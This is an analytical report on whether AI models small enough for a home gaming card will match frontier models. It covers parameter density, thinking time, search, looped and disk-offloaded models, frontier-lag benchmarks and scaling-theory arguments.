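| 11 million | 145,000-fold | 5 years | 8.6 years |

A model that runs on a gaming card could have skills like those of DeepSeek V4 Pro in under two years without approaching any known limit. It would have a fiftieth of the larger model's capacity for storing facts, so far fewer facts would be available to it unless it could look them up. At the slower rate, five years of progress would reduce the parameters needed to about 1.6 billion, which is ambitious but not absurd. The extrapolation is therefore evidence against using the 3.5-month doubling time as a long-range forecast, but much weaker evidence against slower progress.

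### The human brain as a comparison

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, estimated in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that there was a 75% chance a single gaming PC of that time could run human-level AI at human speed. His standard for human-level was the ability to do original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. His estimate allowed a few years after the invention of such a system for people to make it efficient.

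Byrnes's estimate of the computation starts from the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each one passes on a signal between 0.1 and 1 times a second. If a computer needs one operation to imitate each signal, the whole brain takes at most 10^14 operations a second. The RTX 4090, the top gaming card at the time, performs 8.3 × 10^13. Byrnes thinks the true requirement is much lower, perhaps by a factor of 100, because a program can do what a brain circuit does without simulating every part of it. The median estimate on the prediction site Metaculus was far higher, at 3 × 10^17 operations a second, or about 3,600 of these cards, even though it was for a lower standard of human-level AI.

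For memory, Byrnes assumed that about a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, stores the kind of knowledge a language model has, and that this knowledge compresses to about 10 billion bits. The whole cortex would then hold around 100 billion bits, or roughly 10 GB. As a check, he noted that someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate about the same amount.

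In June 2024 Byrnes conceded that this figure was shaky. Kim Peek, an American with an extraordinary memory, reportedly knew at least 9,000 books almost word for word, which might take 3 GB or considerably more to store. Byrnes raised his upper estimate to 100 GB but kept his original probabilities.

The correction matters more if the information has to be stored in a model's parameters. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, 10 GB corresponds to 22–40 billion parameters, which a current gaming card can hold at 4 bits each. 100 GB corresponds to 220–400 billion, too many for the card. But 100 GB is probably more than necessary, because doing science at von Neumann's level doesn't require memorizing thousands of books.

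Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, objected in response to a draft that the brain may spread its information over so many synapses because this reduces the computation that thinking requires. If so, compressing the information would increase the computation. Byrnes replied that GPT-3 already seems to do about ten times as much "thinking" per operation as the brain's language areas, though the comparison depends on his guess at how long a thought takes.

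Memory speed is another difficulty. A graphics card reaches its full speed only when it can reuse the numbers it has fetched from memory. If it had to fetch one byte for every signal in the brain, it would need to read 100,000 GB a second, but the RTX 4090 reads only 1,000. A faithful simulation would therefore need at least a hundred cards. Byrnes's estimate holds only if the brain's methods can be rewritten to suit the chip, which he expects.

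The brain is reasonable evidence that no physical law keeps a home computer below human level. It is much weaker evidence about language models, since nobody knows whether today's training methods can find anything as efficient. Byrnes's own main doubt is that researchers will miss some important principle the brain uses and make up for it with scale. Home computers would then stay below human level until someone discovered the principle, even if their hardware was already good enough.

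## Can thinking time, search and disk storage stand in for parameters?

A density ceiling would limit what a model of a given size can do by itself. The owner of a home computer could still get more capability by letting the model work longer on each problem, connecting it to a search engine, choosing a design that uses each weight more than once, or running a model much larger than the graphics card's memory by keeping most of it on disk. Most of these options take extra time, so their value depends on how fast home machines are.

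### How fast a home machine writes

With one conversation running, reading the weights from memory usually takes longer than the arithmetic, which sets an upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights read per token

The RTX 4090 reads about 1,000 GB a second, so it can't produce more than 51 tokens a second from the 19.5 GB file of Qwen3.8-27B. Real speeds are lower. *Qwen3.6:27b Local Evaluation* measured 35 tokens a second for the previous version of the model on an RTX 3090, an older gaming card with 24 GB. When four layers didn't fit on the card and had to run from ordinary memory, the speed fell to about 10.

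At 40 tokens a second, a million tokens take 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours. Reasoning models use a lot of tokens. IntuitionLabs reports a test in which the programmer Simon Willison gave Qwen3.8-27B a simple task at its default setting. The model wrote 22,276 tokens of reasoning to produce 3,223 tokens of output. Together, these would take about eleven minutes at that speed.

### Working longer on a problem

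A model can use extra time to write a longer chain of reasoning, in which it checks its steps and goes back when something fails. It can also attempt the problem many times and then pick one answer, by majority vote or with a checker. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right and the attempts are independent, 64 attempts give a 96% chance that at least one is right:

1 − 0.95^64 ≈ 0.96

*QED-Nano* (2026) shows how much a very small model can gain from extra thinking time. The model has 4 billion parameters, few enough for a phone, and was trained to write proofs for olympiad problems. Part of the training rewarded it for improving its reasoning during a long proof. Working alone, it scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench, a set of problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. With up to 2 million tokens per problem and a program to guide it, it scored 57%, close to Gemini 3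 Pro, a much larger Google model that runs in data centres. On another set of proofs, its score rose from 45% to 63%. Generating 2 million tokens takes 14 hours at 40 tokens a second, though a model this small runs faster on a gaming card. The comparison covers only proof-writing, the skill QED-Nano was built for, whereas Gemini 3 Pro is a general model.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) adopts the hypothesis that performance depends on training compute multiplied by inference compute (the computation used to run the model), so halving one and doubling the other leaves performance unchanged. This gives a rough rule for how much extra thinking a smaller model needs. Suppose two models are trained on the same text, and one is a tenth the size of the other. The small model had a tenth of the training compute, so it needs ten times the inference compute for an equally good answer.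 Each of its tokens takes a tenth as much compute, so it has to write 100 times as many. A 1,000-token answer becomes 100,000 tokens, which takes 42 minutes at 40 tokens a second. If the larger model also had ten times as much training text, the small one needs a million tokens and seven hours. Returns diminish under this rule, because each further gain takes a multiple of the time already used. The rule must also fail at some point, because no amount of thinking would let a tiny model do everything a huge one can.

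Repeated attempts have a different limit, because correct answers get harder to pick out as they get rarer. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. If 20% of the attempts are correct, 83% of the accepted answers are correct. If only 1% are correct, the figure drops to 17%, and making more attempts does not raise it. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar result in a simplified mathematical model, where extra attempts help more than extra training when the scorer is good and the task is easy enough, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. With majority voting, if the model's most common answer is wrong, more votes make that answer more likely to win.

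*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) predicts that thinking time will replace size mainly on hard problems with checkable answers. This fits the other result if "hard" means problems that the model sometimes solves. On open-ended work, such as judging whether a plan is sensible, there is often no easy way to check the answer, and a better base model may help more than extra thinking time. A larger model may also make better use of extra time, because its attempts are better and more varied. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared the usual methods on eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters. No method was best in every case, but for each type of model, the best achievable score kept rising as compute increased.

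Checking proofs carefully can take far more computation than writing them. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes how NVIDIA tested a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on olympiad proofs. For the hardest problems, the model wrote 128 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and then revised the best 32 over up to eight rounds. The first round alone takes 128 + 128 × 64 = 8,320 runs. If a run averaged 10,000 tokens, well under the permitted 256,000, the round would take 83 million tokens. At 100 tokens a second, a realistic speed for a model with so few active parameters, a home computer would need almost ten days to finish that round for one problem. Running several attempts at once saves time because the computer can use each weight it reads for all of them, but each attempt needs its own working memory.

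### Looking facts up

Search makes up for facts the model hasn't stored. The model writes a query, a program fetches web pages or documents, and the model reads the answer in them.

The developers of Local Deep Research, a free program of this kind, advertise a score of about 95% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, with "Qwen3.6-27B on a 3090", according to Release Alert's *local deep research*. The project's own results table, *ldr benchmarks*, includes the run behind this claim. On 1 May 2026, the model answered 287 of 300 questions correctly (95.7%), taking just under two minutes per question. In a second run nine days later, it answered 474 of 500 correctly (94.8%). The table doesn't list a graphics card for either run, so only the advertisement links the results to an RTX 3090, though that card can run the model.

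The score is less impressive than it looks. Qwen3.6-27B graded its own answers. The questions are public, so it may have seen some of them in training. The table has no run without search, so we can't tell how much search improved the score. With 300 questions, sampling error alone gives the score a range of about 93% to 97.5%. Above all, SimpleQA asks for checkable facts that are already on the web. A high score shows that the model can find and read such a fact, but not that it could combine many of them into a sound plan.

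Other rows in the table suggest that size matters more as the search gets harder. Qwen3.5-9B, with a third of the parameters, scored 91.2% on SimpleQA. On xbench-DeepSearch, which requires longer searches, it scored 59%, compared with 77% for a Qwen3.6 model. That test had only 100 questions, and the models belong to different generations, so size may explain only part of the gap.

Using web search makes a local model less secret. These runs used Serper, a commercial search service, which can see the queries but not the model's answers. But Local Deep Research can also search documents on the user's disk, so someone who has already downloaded the relevant papers doesn't need to send queries to an outside service.

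### Using the same layers three times

A looped model sends each token through some of its layers repeatedly, which gives it the depth of a larger model without more weights to store. The American company Thinking Machines Lab released one, Inkling 2 Mini, in November 2026. It has 24 layers and runs the middle 12 three times (Faisal, 2026, *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini*), so each token passes through the equivalent of 12 + 3 × 12 = 48 layers. It is also a mixture-of-experts model, with 3.4 billion of its 26.4 billion parameters active, and takes up about 20 GB.

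Inkling 2 Mini solves 48.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE v1.1, more than any other open-weight model with under 100 billion parameters, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026). The company also says the model takes about nine minutes on an average task in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with more than 38 for Qwen3.8-27B. These are the developer's own figures, but Artificial Analysis (2026) also places the model among the best for its number of active parameters.

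Thinking Machines Lab built a research version with an adjustable number of passes, which helps isolate the effect of looping. Without written reasoning, the model could do tasks that take a person 16 seconds when it used one pass, and 37 seconds when it used three. Its scores on factual recall tests did not improve. Looping lets a model reason more without helping it store more facts, so the company relies on search to supply them.

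The extra passes slow the model because they raise the number of weights read per token from 3.4 billion to 5.4 billion, though this is still a fifth of what a dense 27-billion-parameter model reads. They can also increase working memory. *LT2* notes that a plain looped model attends to the earlier text again on every pass, so both the computation and the stored keys and values grow with the number of passes. With more efficient attention, its looped model with 1.4 billion parameters competes with ordinary models of 3 to 4 billion. This is a two- to threefold rise in capability density, so looping may raise a ceiling on density as well as work around it.

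### Keeping most of the model on disk

A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its experts (groups of parameters) for each token, so a program can keep the parts that every token uses in memory and fetch the rest from the drive.

Colibrì does this on an extreme scale. Ferreira (2026), in *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model*, called it slow but "a start" in July 2026. It runs GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, on a laptop with 25 GB of memory. According to Sleeping Robots' *Running a 744B Model on Strix Halo with Colibri*, about 10 GB stays in memory and the 19,456 experts, some 370 GB, stay on the drive, which works out at 19 MB per expert. Each token uses 8 experts in each of 75 layers:

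75 × 8 × 19 MB ≈ 11 GB

The developer's drive delivered about 1 GB a second, so each token took at least 11 seconds. KOCPC reports that the developer measured 0.05 to 0.1 tokens a second, with memory use peaking at around 20 GB. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take between one and a half and three hours.

Better machines help, but not enough. *GLM 5.2 ds4 gguf* describes a similar program that reached about 0.4 tokens a second on a PC with a 16 GB gaming card. Faster drives also help only up to a point. In *A 150B MoE on a Developer Laptop*, Stevens (2026) ran a smaller model this way without a usable graphics chip and found that the drive accounted for under 11 seconds of a 200-token run, so even an instant drive could have saved no more than that.

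Ordinary memory, the tier between the graphics card and the drive, is more promising. The speeds below come from the developer JustVugg's own documentation, *colibrì*. The first four rows use a 24 GB workstation card in a desktop with 62 GB of ordinary memory.

| Model | Where the weights are | Tokens per second | Time for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 4 bits | graphics card | 105 | 2.6 hours |
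| Inkling 2 Mini, 4 bits | graphics card | 41 | 7 hours |
| Inkling 2 Mini, 4 bits | ordinary memory, card unused | 8 | 35 hours |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 2 bits | card and ordinary memory | 56 | 5 hours |
| GLM-5.2, 4 bits | 128 GB of memory, rest on the drive | 1.8 | 6 days |
| GLM-5.2, 4 bits | 25 GB laptop, mostly on the drive | 0.05–0.1 | 4–8 months |

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion parameters plus another 51 billion in lookup tables for short runs of tokens, far more than the roughly 40 billion that fit on a top gaming card. Yet at 2 bits per weight, it runs faster than Inkling 2 Mini, with some loss of accuracy. The largest sparse model a home computer can run therefore depends on the computer's ordinary memory as well as its graphics card.

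Edge0, a company that makes models for personal devices, released Edge0-145B on 12 November 2026. Edge0 (2026) says that the model, which has 145 billion parameters with about 10 billion active, produces over 80 tokens a second on a laptop while using at most 29 GB of memory. The most-used experts sit in graphics memory, a library of about 40 GB of experts sits in system memory, and about 48 GB of vocabulary data can stay on the drive because the model reads it only on demand.

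These claims need checking. KIberblick's *Edge0-145B* (2026) notes that Edge0 did not specify the test laptop, ran most of the benchmarks itself and had not yet published its technical report. The memory figures are also hard to reconcile, because a MacBook has one shared memory and a 29 GB peak can't include a 40 GB library. The speed is more believable, because KIberblick reports that the model is based on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Colibrì's developer ran at 56 tokens a second.

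### What a home system still lacks

Running a model from disk makes it generate tokens so slowly that long thinking becomes impractical. The 25,500 tokens that Qwen3.8-27B used for Willison's simple task would take GLM-5.2 three to six days to generate on the 25 GB laptop. Home users therefore have to trade model size against thinking time, and memory bandwidth limits how much of each they can have. The best compromise at present is probably a sparse model that fits in the graphics card's memory and ordinary memory combined.

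This slowness offers more protection against some tasks than others. Someone who spends months planning an attack can leave several computers running overnight to get an answer, but a hacker trying to stay ahead of a defender can't wait that long. Renting faster machines removes the delay, but then a hosting company could notice the misuse.

Long tasks are harder to speed up. An agent that takes hundreds of steps must finish each one before starting the next, so running several attempts in parallel doesn't make any of them finish sooner. Mistakes also carry over from step to step, and a checker that sees only the final result may have to reject days of work. Small models already do worse on such tasks.

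Search can't supply facts that nobody has written down, such as the small adjustments an experienced technician makes to get a difficult procedure to work. It also helps less when a model has too little background knowledge to identify what it should look up. A chemist notices that a recipe is missing a step because of everything else they know about chemistry, but a model with less of that knowledge may never search for the step.

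## Will models on home computers catch up with the frontier or fall further behind?

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that can run on a single gaming graphics card trailed the best models overall by 6 to 12 months, a delay called the frontier lag. If the lag stays constant, models on home computers will be able to do next year what the best data-centre models can do this year. The gap in ability can grow even if the lag stays constant, so the two need to be measured separately.

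### The lag in August 2025

Epoch AI picked the best open-weight models that fit on the top gaming graphics card of their time. It drew one straight line through these models' scores over time and another through the record scores of frontier models. The lag is the average time between the two lines.

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
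| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | 12.4 months |

The first three rows overlap, because the index included the other two tests. That leaves two kinds of evidence, exam-style tests and people's votes, and the lag is much longer in the votes. Epoch AI warns that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than the tests suggest, because of benchmark tuning. The longer lag in LM Arena's votes is consistent with that, although votes don't reflect ability alone. For everyday use, a year is probably a better estimate of the lag than six months.

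Local models were also improving faster on LM Arena, by 125 points a year against 80 for frontier models. In August 2025 the best local model on Epoch AI's list scored 1,382 and GPT-5 scored 1,461. At those rates, the 79-point gap would shrink by 45 points a year and close in May 2027. Both trends can't continue beyond that point, because home models would then be better than frontier models, and any company with a data centre can run the best home model too.

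### Local models of 2026

The estimate is now more than a year old. A simple way to update it is to find when a frontier model first scored about as well as a newer local model.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)*, Alibaba's hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model scores 144. So does the open-weight model that Google released on 2 April 2026, the day Gemma 4 came out. Frontier models passed that level in early 2025, when Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 142 in February and OpenAI's o3 scored 147 in April. The local models were therefore 10 to 13 months behind. However, the Qwen model's score is imprecise, with an interval of 141 to 151 that includes GPT-5's score.

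Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) suggests a shorter lag. In April, Qwen3.5-27B scored 42 on the company's index, the same as GPT-5 at medium effort (a setting for how long the model reasons). Gemma 4 31B scored 39, the same as GPT-5 at low effort. GPT-5 had come out eight months earlier. But these were not GPT-5's strongest settings, so an older frontier model may have reached the same scores first, which would make the lag longer.

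Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index when it was released in August (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). If the index did not change between April and August, this puts the model between GPT-5 at medium effort and GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026 and scored 57.

| Local model | Released | Measure | Frontier models at a similar level | Lag |
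|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 2025 | GPQA Diamond | o1, December 2024 | 7 months |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | February 2026 | ECI | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3, February–April 2025 | 10–12 months |
| Gemma 4 | April 2026 | ECI | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3, February–April 2025 | 11–13 months |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5 at low effort, August 2025 | 8 months |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, August 2025–March 2026 | 5–12 months |

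Epoch AI's range has therefore held up fairly well, with the broader measure pointing to the long end of it.

Models with the same total score can have very different strengths. Qwen3.5-27B scored 55 on a group of agentic tests, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, while GPT-5 at medium effort scored 46. But on a test that rewards correct facts and penalizes made-up ones, Qwen3.5-27B scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10. Alibaba's own 397-billion-parameter model scored −30 on the same test. Artificial Analysis concludes that extra reasoning can't close this gap for models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, which agrees with Li's finding that rare facts take up room in a model.

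Artificial Analysis has since put harder tests into its index, and Qwen3.8-27B's score has dropped from 52 to 20, though the model hasn't changed. Thinking Machines Lab reports that Inkling 2 Mini, the looped model from November, beats rivals such as Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 31B and Muse Glimmer (another recent small model) on DeepSWE and on the Vals Index, another composite measure, where it scores 46.5%. On the broader Artificial Analysis index, it also scores 20, so it is faster than the Qwen model of three months earlier but does no better. Ollama's *inkling-2-mini* page recommends a Mac with at least 32 GB of memory, more than the base MacBook Pro has.

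The scores of Qwen's 27-billion-parameter model on individual tests show how much depends on the choice of test.

| Test | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 90.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 79.8% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 34.2% |
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 5.6% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 0.5% |

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, the best frontier systems had reached 87.4% by October 2026, less than 8 points ahead of this home model. On version 4.1, the home model solves about one task in eighteen. The older test alone would suggest that home models had nearly caught up, but the low score on the new version shows that there is a great deal of work this model can't yet do. It doesn't prove that Alibaba tuned the model to the old version, because the new tasks are harder for every model.

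### Large open-weight models are much closer

Counting models of all sizes, open-weight models have trailed the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), since January 2026, according to a comparison Epoch AI published that spring. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 152 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153. On the Artificial Analysis index that April, the best open-weight model was 6 points behind the frontier, and the best with under 32 billion parameters was 15 points behind.

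The four-month figure is for models that mostly need a data centre, so it should not be used for home computers. But it shows how soon developers of small models can download a strong model to use as a teacher. By the summer, The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* reported a score of 57 for Kimi K3, the same score GPT-5.4 had in the spring.

Home models can stay the same length of time behind the frontier while the gap in ECI points grows. In April 2026, the local models at 144 were about 15 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159. The best score is now 173. If home models are still a year behind, they are now at the level of GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154 in December 2025, and the gap has grown to 19 points. To stay a year behind, they would have to gain those 19 points in the next twelve months.

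### Where small models fail at the command line

Composite scores don't show why a small model fails. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) looks for reasons in terminal tasks, in which a model types commands to set up a server, repair code or process data. It compares the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 with two 9-billion-parameter models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained further for this kind of work. It uses two tests, an easier one with 100 tasks and a harder one, Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 89.

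| | Qwen3.5-9B | Tmax-9B | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier test, one attempt | 42.0% | 55.1% | 72.8% |
| Harder test, one attempt | 21.6% | 31.5% | 62.3% |
| Easier test, at least one success in 32 attempts | 85.0% | 84.0% | 92.0% |
| Overconfidence on the easier test | 38 points | 22 points | 13 points |
| Overconfidence on the harder test | 41 points | 24 points | 15 points |

Qwen3.5-9B's success rate fell by half on the harder test, while GLM-5.2's fell by only a seventh. We would expect this if small models were keeping up best on easy work.

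All three models repeated steps, ignored parts of the instructions and checked their work poorly, but the small ones did so more often. The small models also failed many tasks that they could sometimes solve. With 32 attempts per task, Tmax-9B solved 61.8% of the harder tasks at least once, about as many as GLM-5.2 solved in a single attempt.

The small models were much worse at recognizing which attempts had worked. Suvarna and colleagues asked each model to score the same 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at every task. On the easier test, picking at random would yield a successful attempt 42.0% of the time, and perfect judgement would yield one 85.0% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B's choices succeeded 54.2% of the time and GLM-5.2's 64.6%. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded only once in 32 attempts but judged 31 of them successful.

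Before each task, the models estimated their chance of success from the description alone. The last two rows of the table show how much the average estimate exceeded the actual success rate. A home system that relied on these estimates to decide when to try again or ask a stronger model would often decide wrongly.

Some of this weakness may be easy to repair. The models had to judge attempts from a log of the commands and their output, and could not run their own tests. Poor judgement matters less when success is obvious, as when a program either works or crashes. The software used to run the model also makes a large difference. Qwen3.5-9B scored 43.1% on the easier test with a program designed for small models and 25.0% with OpenHands, a general-purpose one.

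The results are also for models much smaller than the best a gaming card can run. Qwen3.8-27B scored 79.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while GLM-5.2 scored 62.3% in this study. Artificial Analysis used a different setup, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is too large to treat a 9-billion-parameter model as typical of all home models. A model of that size fairly represents what an ordinary laptop could run in early 2026.

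### Why diminishing returns could close the gap

There is a theoretical argument that home models should eventually catch up. It comes from *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, which compares a leading company, whose spending on training grows every year, with someone who always has $1,000 to spend. The paper calls the second person's models "meek". Both benefit from cheaper chips and better methods, and both get diminishing returns from compute. The loss follows a formula of the Chinchilla type:

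L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is effective training compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra compute. The paper assumes that each year chips provide 1.4 times as much computation per dollar and better methods make that computation 2.8 times as effective. The $1,000 budget therefore buys 1.4 × 2.8 ≈ 3.9 times as much effective compute each year. The company also increases its spending 3.6-fold each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold.

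If both start with $1,000, which buys 10^20 operations, the difference in loss after t years is:

ΔL = 0.85 × (3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

| Years | Company's budget | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.01 |

The gap grows for a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the company's advantage in compute keeps growing. It shrinks because the company has by then gained most of the available improvement, while a developer with the small budget is still gaining it. The last row also shows that long before the gap disappears, the company would have to spend about as much as the whole world economy produces in a year.

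This version doesn't describe most home users, who download models that somebody else has trained. The paper's second version covers them by fixing the budget for running a model. The paper estimates from falling prices that the effective size of the model a user can run on that budget grows ninefold a year. Under the Chinchilla rule, training compute rises with the square of model size, so the compute behind that model grows 81-fold a year, and better training methods raise this to 227-fold. The frontier grows only 14-fold a year, so the user quickly catches up and then has the best model there is.

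That conclusion depends heavily on the ninefold figure, and the argument doesn't settle the question at realistic rates. Part of the ninefold figure comes from cheaper chips, but the memory in home machines has stopped growing. Without hardware gains, Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for open-weight models was only about threefold. Using three instead of nine gives 3² × 2.8 = 25-fold growth, still ahead of the frontier. But by the paper's own account, this calculation counts some of the progress in training methods twice. If we leave out the factor of 2.8 to avoid that, growth is only ninefold and home users fall further behind.

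The evidence in the paper is also mixed. The gap to the best model narrowed quickly for models sold at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, but seemed constant or growing for models with 7 billion parameters. According to the paper, models of that size were at the frontier in 2023, so the theory predicts that their gap will peak around 2027. The largest gap on MMLU-Pro appeared in 2023–24, which doesn't fit the prediction.

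### Why some gaps never close

Whether the gap closes also depends on what we measure. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, generalized the argument, together with the three researchers who had first made it. They replaced loss with any measure of performance P that never falls as compute rises. They call a measure "meek" if the gap vanishes in the long run for every pair of growth rates b > a > 1:

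P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

Every other measure is "mighty". They proved that a measure with an upper limit is always meek, because both sides eventually approach the same limit. Provided its growth is reasonably regular, a measure without an upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log C). The result also holds if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially.

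Suppose two budgets grow 14-fold and 3.9-fold a year, the rates from the first paper. If performance rises with log C, the gap after t years is t × (log 14 − log 3.9), which keeps growing. If it rises with log(log C), the gap settles at log(log 14 ÷ log 3.9), or about 0.66. The smaller budget keeps falling further behind on any measure that rises faster than log(log C), and most measures without an upper limit rise much faster.

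The share of games that a chess engine wins against humans can't exceed 100%, and a cheap phone now beats world champions, so small machines have caught up on this measure. Engines' strength relative to each other may have no such limit. An engine with more compute can keep getting stronger for a long time, even after the extra strength stops making a difference against humans.

For language models, the corresponding pair is the success rate on a fixed task and the length of task that a model can complete. Suppose a task takes n steps, and a model has a small chance ε of failing at each one, independently of the others. The length at which it succeeds half the time is then:

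n = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69 ÷ ε

Suppose also that a home model always makes ten times as many errors per step as a frontier model. The rows below show three successive stages of progress.

| Errors per step, home and frontier | Success on a 100-step task, home and frontier | Steps completed half the time, home and frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.1% | 37% and 90% | 69 and 693 |
| 0.1% and 0.01% | 90% and 99% | 693 and 6,931 |
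| 0.01% and 0.001% | 99% and 99.9% | 6,931 and 69,314 |

The two models are becoming equally good by the measure in the middle column, but the gap in the right-hand column grows from about 600 steps to over 60,000. Both columns are calculated from the same error rates. Real steps aren't independent, since a model can notice and correct a mistake, but the two measures would still differ.

This explains the scores of Qwen3.8-27B well. On tests that are a year or two old, the home model is nearing the maximum score and looks almost as good as frontier models. When test makers then write longer and harder tasks, a large gap reappears. An analyst's choice of when to replace the test can therefore determine whether home models appear to be catching up or falling behind.

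For safety, the right measure depends on the harm. Fogelson and colleagues note that some harms become possible mostly once a model crosses a fixed threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. Such a measure has an upper limit, since a model either reaches the threshold or doesn't. Other quantities, such as the number of targets someone can attack at once, have no obvious limit. In contests between an attacker and a defender, even a tiny advantage can decide the outcome, so the side with the best model may keep winning even as the average difference in ability shrinks.

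Some of the frontier's progress may also never reach other developers. The theory assumes that all developers share improvements in methods, but companies keep some of them secret. Secrecy would make home models improve more slowly, but it would not stop them from improving as long as some advances remain public.

### A fixed memory is different from a fixed budget

Neither paper accounts for memory, the constraint that matters most for a home computer. Their small developer has a fixed budget that pays for larger models as compute gets cheaper, but a gaming card's memory stays the same. The theorem about measures with an upper limit works because both sides approach the same limit, and a model restricted to 32 billion parameters may approach a lower one. In the Chinchilla formula, extra training can't remove the part of the loss that depends on model size.

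Home models can therefore catch up with the frontier overall only if capability per parameter keeps rising, which is in doubt. If it stops, they can still catch up, but only on tests where 32 billion parameters are enough to reach the top score, as appears to be the case for GPQA Diamond. We can't tell from the theory whether a dangerous capability would require more parameters than that.

With the diminishing returns described in the two papers, home models eventually reach any fixed level of capability. A density ceiling would permanently keep them from passing a certain level, though the lag would look normal for years before they reached it. The steady record since 2023 is evidence that local models have not yet hit such a ceiling, but it can't show how far away the ceiling is.

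### When might a gaming card run a model like Mythos?

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a useful target for a forecast because Fogelson and colleagues cite its documentation when they note that more capable models can cause bigger harms. There are two simple ways to estimate when a gaming card could run a model that capable.

One calculation starts from a large open-weight model and estimates when a smaller one will match it. At the densing law's pace, the number of parameters needed for a given level of capability falls from 1.6 trillion to 32 billion in 20 months. Anthropic hasn't published Mythos Preview's size, so the calculation has to start from the date when an open-weight model of known size reaches the same level. If a model with 1.6 trillion parameters did so in August 2026, four months after Mythos Preview, a 32-billion-parameter model running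 on a gaming card would do so in April 2028.

The other method adds the frontier lag of six to twelve months to April 2026, which gives October 2026 to April 2027. That is a year or more earlier than the first estimate.

The two methods disagree because the densing law describes the models with the most capability per parameter, and giant models are rarely among them. When Willison reported Qwen3.8-27B's score of 52 in August, an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.7 trillion parameters, then only days old, was one point ahead on the same index. The shrinking method would have predicted a wait of nearly two years before a model a sixtieth of that size caught up. For recall of rare facts, the method predicts too short a wait, since models of a fixed size have hardly improved. The lag is the better basis for forecasting reasoning and coding, because it compares models that developers have actually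 released.

The early end of the lag forecast has passed with no sign that a home model has reached the target. In August, Qwen3.8-27B still scored 5 points lower than GPT-5.4 had in March. If Mythos Preview was at least as capable as GPT-5.4, Qwen3.8-27B was some way below it too. In November, Inkling 2 Mini did not improve on Qwen3.8-27B's overall score. Alibaba has since released Qwen4 35B-A3B, which fits on a top gaming card at 4 bits per parameter, but it would have to be a very large improvement on these models to reach the target.

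The late end is still plausible. The 10-to-13-month lag on the ECI would put a comparable model on a gaming card between February and May 2027. In April 2026, home models scored 144 and the public frontier about 159. Frontier models had taken roughly a year to cover that distance, so home models would have to improve at the same pace to meet those dates. Benchmark tuning and the frontier's growing lead on long tasks are both reasons to expect a later date for real work than for test scores.

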